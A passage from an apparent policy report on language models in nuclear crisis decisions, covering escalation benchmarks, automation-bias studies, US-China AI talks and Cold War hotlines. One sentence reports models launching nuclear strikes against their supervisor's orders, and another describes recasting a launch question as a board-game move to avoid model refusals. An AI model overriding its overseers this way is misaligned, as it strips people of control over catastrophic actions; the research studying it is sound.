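For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, gave models written scenarios instead of having them compete. They put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in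 fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

The gap between 2 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a long game offers many chances to cross the line. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one such choice would be:

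1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the rules, the stories and the models themselves.

### The same question, different answers

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. On the crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek's model was the least consistent and Google's Gemini the most, although Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, and a lower setting would probably have made the answers more uniform, but not better.

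The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences aren't necessarily bias, since some states, including Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that warned that the state's survival was at risk and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

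The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. When the state was already certain to win without one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English, but in none of the 30 runs in Japanese. With the prompt kept in English, the launch rate was 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English and 37 per cent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese.

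Four other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and situation. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost by holding back. Touchent's prompt demanded victory and did not mention civilians or ethics. He also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore do not reflect such refusals, a form of restraint that a real user might encounter.

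### Earlier experiments with language models

Much of this research follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary countries at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

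All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

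Those experiments did not compare models with people, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did. National security experts and teams simulated by AI models played the same two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive.

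The models' aggression depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a team's discussion or only state its decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and giving the players different backgrounds did not make them behave as different people would. This is a serious weakness when using models to simulate a government, where advisers disagree and may talk the leader out of a bad idea.

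Developers have since replaced the 2024 models several times, so these results are weak evidence of how often current systems escalate. Newer work has confirmed that the models are unpredictable, but it is much less clear whether they generally tend to escalate.

### How people use a machine's advice

If officers and leaders make the final decisions, the effect of an AI model's advice depends on how they treat it. They may trust it too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

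Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both mistakes in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

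Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those with more knowledge and experience judged it better. But their participants were members of the public, and military training might make people either more careful or more willing to defer to equipment.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge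 of AI, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. By the study's measure, they were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, since both groups failed to switch to it in about 45 per cent of trials. Some participants may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it.

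Military training may not explain all of the difference between the groups. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The task also involved no danger and no superior officer waiting for an answer.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe a wargame they ran at RAND, an American research organisation, in which people commanded autonomous forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is risky because a rival may be unable to see the setting or may misread it. One game can show that such a problem is possible but not how likely it is, and Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios.

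### What this means for limits on military AI

No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control. The more realistic concern is that a model's advice reaches commanders or leaders through their staff. The Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in 2023, according to Rivera and colleagues. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could magnify leaders' blind spots in a crisis and overwhelm them with information.

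The models' inconsistency is the finding with the clearest consequences for policy. An officer who asks a question once sees one confident answer and cannot tell that asking again might have produced the opposite. A government could require developers to ask a system the same questions many times before anyone relies on it, varying the wording, the language and the time pressure. Developers would have to test the exact system in use, including its instructions and documents, and repeat the tests after each update. These tests would not show whether the advice is good, since a system could give the same bad advice every time.

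The experiments with people suggest that training, and honest information about how well a system has been tested, can reduce automation bias. They also show that requiring a person to approve every decision is not enough, since even the cadets sometimes abandoned a correct answer on bad advice. The results may apply to radar operators, but nobody has shown that they apply to a president. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is very different from judging an enemy government's intentions over several days.

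None of these studies can show how likely a language model would be to recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Nor do they justify treating one country's models as safer. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the two models that most often recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use were Chinese, but the model that recommended them least often was also Chinese. It is also unclear whether the models are more dangerous than people, since neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people complete the same tasks.

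Writers disagree about whether governments should use such simulations at all. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, though he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame with language models should influence military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument for its safety that others can check. One reason is that a model may both choose a country's actions and decide their results, so its errors can become facts in the simulation. For now, Matlin would use wargames to find faults in the models.

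Running more games does not solve this problem by itself. League and Dawson point out that a thousand runs of one model can give a very precise answer that is still wrong, because every run has the same bias. They argue that detecting the bias requires a comparison with something outside the model, such as mathematically optimal play. In their Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. For nuclear crises, they propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose their moves from a menu. This fairly cheap experiment could show how much of the escalation in earlier studies came from the design of the games.

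## Why the United States and China began talking, and what they have agreed

Chinese and American figures have both argued for talks on the grounds that a malfunctioning AI system could look like an attack. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned of this on 12 May 2026, the day before President Trump arrived in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, gave a similar reason that autumn. Each government also has aims the other does not share, which helps explain why their September agreement is only three sentences long.

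### China's reasons for talking

China set out its public position on military AI in a paper it submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021. China asked states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It warned that AI weapons could lead to strategic miscalculation and upset the balance between major powers, and said that people must bear the final responsibility for such weapons. These are recognisable concerns about strategic stability, but they also suit a country that believes its rival is ahead, since a rule against seeking absolute advantage would restrain the leader most. The paper did not commit China to any specific limit on its forces.

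The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles AI as well as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its diplomats are used to negotiating general principles among many states, and Chinese officials regularly present talks with Washington as an addition to work at the United Nations. On 28 September 2026, for example, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI and that China was also ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China to Maintain Communication with the US through AI Dialogue* (2026).

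The Communist Party's concern for its own security also shapes the Chinese position. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the party's national security doctrine gives top priority to political security, meaning the party's own hold on power. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. When President Xi Jinping asks that AI remain under human control, an American official may think of weapons or of a model that escapes its developers, while a Chinese official may also think of software that spreads forbidden political ideas.

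Chinese officials and scholars complain that the United States uses safety and security as a pretext for keeping technology from China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of expert opinion, also reports her view that co-operation would require both sides to share information, because China would not accept risk assessments and compliance rules that the United States had defined alone.

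Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning made a related complaint on 16 November, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. She objected to drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive circles in AI (Zeng, *Foreign Ministry*, 2026). Export controls on advanced chips are the barrier that matters most to China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's conduct at the May summit partly as an attempt to gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls.

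Talks with the United States also confirm China's standing as one of the two leading AI powers. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cai's view that a few technological powers should not govern AI on their own. None of these scholars speaks for the government, but their arguments help shape the Chinese debate.

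### American reasons for talking

Bessent has described the talks mainly as a way to avoid surprises. In September he called for a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he hoped the two governments would compare how they test advanced models before release.

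In May, Bessent had given another reason for the talks, to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The AI company Anthropic had released its Mythos model in April, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials in both countries. The two governments have a common interest here that they lack in a clash between their armed forces, since neither wants a criminal group to be able to attack its hospitals or banks. The AI Dialogue, at least as Bessent first described it, is therefore not mainly about military AI.

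Some Americans support talks because they could reveal what China is doing. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat who oversaw export controls at the embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She told an audience in San Francisco that if the United States refused to talk, it would not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone how to exploit them (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

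Chu's argument could persuade an American who doubts that China will keep its promises, because the United States would learn something even if China promised nothing. But if the argument leads Chinese officials to expect American officials to look for weaknesses, they will say less about their own malfunctions, which the incident channel is supposed to cover.

The Trump administration also wants to keep America's lead in AI and does not see the talks as a reason to slow down. Trump has said that slowing development would help China catch up. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says cyberattackers are already using. On this view, a channel for discussing incidents is acceptable because it leaves American companies free to build what they like.

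### Unofficial talks since 2019

Researchers had been discussing military AI for years before the two governments did. In 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue. In such dialogues, experts from rival states talk unofficially and pass the results to governments. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks. The two teams met regularly in neutral countries, and the dialogue continued through a change of American president and the COVID-19 pandemic.

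The experts mainly asked whether the two countries could agree on limits to the use of AI in national security. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams came to agree that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that people, not AI systems, should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

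At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams worked on a glossary and discussed its first six terms, which included "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions that each country's government agencies had published rather than writing compromise definitions, which might have hidden disagreements that mattered later. For example, two governments could both promise to restrict "autonomous weapons" while having different machines in mind.

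Brookings ran half of this dialogue, so its favourable account is partly an assessment of its own work. The list of agreed points still shows that Chinese and American specialists could agree on wording about nuclear weapons and human oversight. But the specialists could not commit either government, and "appropriate" oversight can be interpreted in many ways. The organisers said they had worked discreetly partly to give officials the confidence to discuss these questions directly.

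### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI when they met in California on 15 November 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Staff from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one.

The two delegations issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each side had raised an issue that the other did not consider a proper subject for the meeting.

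In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle even earlier, so the idea may have passed from these experts to the officials. The order of events does not prove this, however, and the two presidents could have reached such a modest agreement without either set of talks.

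The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. They had not set a timetable or created a standing body in Geneva, so nothing obliged them to continue when Trump replaced Biden in January 2025.

### From the Beijing summit to New York

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then announced that he and Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. It gave no details of the agenda. Bessent called the planned talks on AI "protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks.

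The two presidents also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They used the phrase much more broadly than nuclear strategists do, to mean a predictable relationship that also covers trade and Taiwan. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), by a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two governments meant different things by it, with Washington coming away "advertising deals" and Beijing "advertising a doctrine". The phrase is therefore not evidence that the two governments have agreed on anything about nuclear forces.

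The summit took place amid serious disputes over AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike US forces.

The talks did not begin within eight weeks. On 4 September, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety in mid-September, with Bessent leading for the United States. When a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm this, Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Huaqiaowang's *Will China and the US Hold an AI Dialogue Soon?* (2026).

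Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, about four months after the Beijing summit. They talked for about eight hours, mostly about trade. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and China had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

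The two governments described the day very differently. Bessent explained his proposal to reporters, while Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave AI a single sentence and did not mention a mechanism. A commentator for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix said the difference was typical, because American officials like to announce concrete results for their audience at home, while Chinese officials stress principles and avoid committing to details too early. Phoenix's *China-US Trade Talks Warm Up the Leaders' Meeting* (2026) also describes the session as the first formal dialogue on AI between the two trade teams.

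### What the September agreement contains

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on 24 September, he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

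Each government then published its own text. The American one is in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are nearly identical but differ in a few words:

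| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
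| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his administration to use "super intelligence" instead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not contain it. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The context makes clear that the channel covers the faulty drone or targeting program most likely to cause trouble today, though someone who took the American text in the researchers' sense could conclude otherwise.

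The dates are less clear. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place, presumably in New York. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked in October about the dialogue's first meeting, the Foreign Ministry did not correct the reporter.

Neither text defines an incident, names the officials who would use the channel or sets a date for opening it. Neither mentions armed forces, though a separate passage in the Chinese text commits the two militaries to concluding a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The AI agreement also does not state how often the dialogue will meet after November, so the governments could let it lapse, as they did after Geneva, without breaking a promise.

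Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each government would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the new contacts between officials as an attempt to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders personally. That aim is sensible given what happened to the Geneva talks, but it can be achieved only if the officials meet.

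### The Shenzhen summit and the missing November exchange

On 8 October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to say when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet or whether senior officials would attend. She told a Bloomberg reporter to ask the responsible Chinese authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *When Will the First Meeting of the China-US AI Dialogue Be Held?*. Her answer suggests the Foreign Ministry might not be in charge of the talks.

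Bessent was more forthcoming in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. He said the governments had agreed to establish the incident channel, but did not describe it as already working. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

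In Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, Trump opposed global rules that he said could hold back AI, while Xi urged the two countries to co-ordinate on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents these statements as different approaches to governing AI. Both are compatible with the September agreement on a telephone line, because that agreement creates no rules.

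The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention such an agreement. In its one sentence on AI, Xi calls for co-ordination against safety risks and for human control over AI in general.

No published source shows that the AI Dialogue exchange due in November took place or that the incident channel has opened. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's on CNBC mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But a conversation between presidents, with trade and Taiwan also on the agenda, is a poor substitute for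 specialists comparing how they test AI models.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. They will probably have to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would leave them less time to discuss AI.

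### The case against the talks and the replies to it

Critics can point out that the September agreement cannot be enforced. Either government could ignore a warning, conceal an incident or stop attending the talks, and the other could only complain. Lonergan's standard, whether the arrangement makes unintended escalation less likely, is fairer than asking whether it restrains either country's AI, but it is also hard to meet. If one side did not answer the channel in a crisis, its silence could add to suspicion because it might look like part of an attack.

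Xiao calls a sweeping framework for co-operation "unrealistic" and wants the two countries to work on narrow problems where the risks are clearly shared. Her suggestions include technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises that simulate AI crises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Officials could do all of this without trusting each other's broader intentions, and it would give them something to discuss between summits.

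Another criticism of the Treasury's leading role is that a warning passed through a finance ministry could arrive too late in a fast-moving crisis. Bessent and He negotiate tariffs, and neither runs the armed forces or intelligence services that would first notice a military AI malfunction. In 2024, the American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, which were better placed to speak for the whole government on security.

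Still, the Treasury has some advantages. The economic teams meet often, have direct access to both presidents and have kept talking through a trade war. Military contacts have been less dependable, and China has suspended them several times in protest, most notably after the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in 2022. The economic channel may therefore be a good place to negotiate an arrangement, provided that the warnings themselves can go through a different channel. Much of what Bessent wants to discuss, such as criminals' access to powerful models, is also not military.

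Having the same people negotiate trade and AI safety also creates a risk that the United States will relax its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese co-operation on AI. China has an obvious interest in such a bargain. The September summit extended the trade truce by two months from 10 November, so when the two sides meet in Miami in December, shortly before the new deadline, each will be looking for concessions to offer the other.

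There is no public evidence of such a trade so far. The United States kept export controls out of its September proposal. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Xi still met Trump and called for co-operation on AI safety, which suggests that China does not make relief from the controls a condition for talking.

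Keeping chips off the agenda protects the American lead, but it also excludes from the talks what China considers the most important American action on AI. Chinese officials may then conclude that the United States wants reports of their accidents while it works to keep their industry behind. Cai's demand for reciprocity is partly a response to this. The United States could meet some of that demand without selling more chips, by reporting its own incidents and sharing its methods of testing models.

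The sceptics' strongest evidence is the record of the talks. The Geneva meeting had no follow-up for two years. Bessent expected talks within eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took more than twice that long to begin. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the May summit left strategic competition unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions instead of resolving them. A forum that produces only announcements might also do harm by letting both governments claim to have dealt with a danger they have barely discussed.

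Former officials and Track 2 participants reply that talks can be useful before they produce an agreement. Chu values what American officials would learn from them. Brookings reports that its experts were able to "puncture myths" about how each country uses AI in national security, which could matter in a crisis if officials would otherwise assume the worst about an unfamiliar system. Outsiders cannot easily check these benefits because the participants meet in private.

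The replies make a better case for starting talks than for the AI Dialogue as it stands. A meeting requires little of either side and commits neither to slowing its work on AI. But officials cannot learn about Chinese systems, correct each other's mistakes or compare testing methods when meetings are not taking place, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams needed years of regular meetings to agree on a few principles and begin a glossary.

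## How hotlines and notification systems have worked

### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no direct line to each other. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter suggesting that he could withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate the letter, encode it and cable it home in sections, so the full text reached Washington about twelve hours after the embassy received it. Before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

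The Soviet embassy in Washington had similar trouble. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that it sent coded cables through the telegraph company Western Union, which sent a messenger by bicycle to collect them. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, his government broadcast his letter to Kennedy on the radio so that it would arrive sooner.

Messages could also fail to reach the people who needed them. The US Navy planned to drop practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, and Washington sent Moscow an explanation of the signal beforehand. Surviving Soviet submarine commanders said they never received it. On 27 October, American ships dropped such charges around the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo and whose crew had not received the explanation.

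### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It began as a pair of teleprinters and has always carried text, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that telegraph was chosen over voice to "allow time to carefully read and then respond". Text also leaves an exact record and spares leaders from relying on an interpreter's first attempt.

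A leader's message goes to a terminal in his own country, which for the United States is in the Pentagon. Operators encrypt it and send it in the sender's language, and the receiving side translates it. The first cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Satellite circuits followed in the 1970s, fax machines in the 1980s and computer messages in 2008. The agreement obliges each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send a message or answer one. Operators test the link every hour, taking turns to send harmless texts such as passages from literature.

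The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a major crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that an officer rang to say the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to reach the president. McNamara asked why the officer was calling him. Hourly tests had kept the hotline working for four years, but he only then learned that it ended in the Pentagon.

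On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet warships were shadowing the American fleet, and their commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention on Israel's side. President Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that Israel had apparently attacked the ship by mistake and that the aircraft were only going to investigate. He asked Kosygin to inform the "proper parties". A little over an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

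Johnson's message went out about three hours after the attack began. Transmission took only minutes. Most of the delay came from finding out what had happened, so a faster machine would not have helped much.

The hotline also carried threats. On 10 June, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day. By then, the two leaders had exchanged about twenty messages in less than a week.

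According to Freeman and McFarland, Washington and Moscow used the link dozens of times during the Cold War. They quote Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, though he had a reason to praise it because he was proposing improvements to it. The link could not settle disagreements about policy. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied by defending the invasion.

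### The duty to report accidents

The hotline let leaders explain an accident but did not require them to. The Accidents Measures Agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, obliges the two countries to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

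The same duty to notify applies if a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications. Each country must also give notice before launching any missile that will fly beyond its territory in the other's direction. Under the agreement, the two governments are to send urgent notices over the hotline.

The agreement would therefore apply if a warning system raised a false alarm or an intruder disrupted one, whether or not AI was involved. But most of these duties apply only if the event "could create" a risk of nuclear war, and each government decides for itself whether it could. After the false alarm of 9 November 1979, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. The United States dismissed his concern in its reply. Washington had judged the alarm a technical fault that it caught within minutes,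 while Moscow saw that American forces had begun to react to an attack that did not exist.

An early notice would have required the United States to admit a failure in its most sensitive equipment to the Soviet Union, the country it used that equipment to monitor. It might also have alarmed Soviet officers who had noticed nothing. These are good reasons for a government to hesitate, and there is little public evidence of how often either side has sent such a message.

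### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and launch notices

Most messages between the United States and the Soviet Union concerned planned events rather than accidents, and leaders did not need to see them. In September 1987, the two countries agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. They began work in 1988, with officers on duty day and night.

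The officers send notices in preset formats over direct links between the two centres, and pass what they receive to the right department. They do not negotiate, and they can send a routine notice without consulting a president about its content. The two governments may also use the centres for messages that no treaty requires.

An agreement of 31 May 1988 requires at least 24 hours' notice before the launch of any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The country planning the launch must give the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The other side's radar crews can then compare what they detect with the notice. A single missile that appears on the announced day and flies towards the announced area is much easier to rule out as a threat, although the notice does not prove that it is harmless, since a government planning an attack could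 disguise it as a test.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators took it for a possible missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the letter went through diplomatic channels and had not reached the radar crews. The centres' usual procedure did not apply because the rocket was not a ballistic missile covered by the 1988 agreement.

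The centres handled their largest volume of messages under New START. Between 2011 and early 2023, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices about their strategic forces, or nearly six a day. Most described routine events, such as moving a missile to a repair plant. The volume mattered because it kept the links in use and gave the officers regular practice.

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Russian and US governments both said that Russia had warned the United States shortly beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction channel. Russia said it gave 30 minutes' notice, and its officials added that the 1988 agreement did not require a warning because the missile was of intermediate range. Although the two countries were on opposite sides of a major war, the channel still carried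 a message that reduced the chance of a misunderstanding.

### The cyber arrangements of 2013

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin extended these methods to computer attacks. Under their agreement, technical teams in the two countries would exchange information about malicious software, and the risk reduction centres would carry questions and notices about serious cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity co-ordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council in a crisis.

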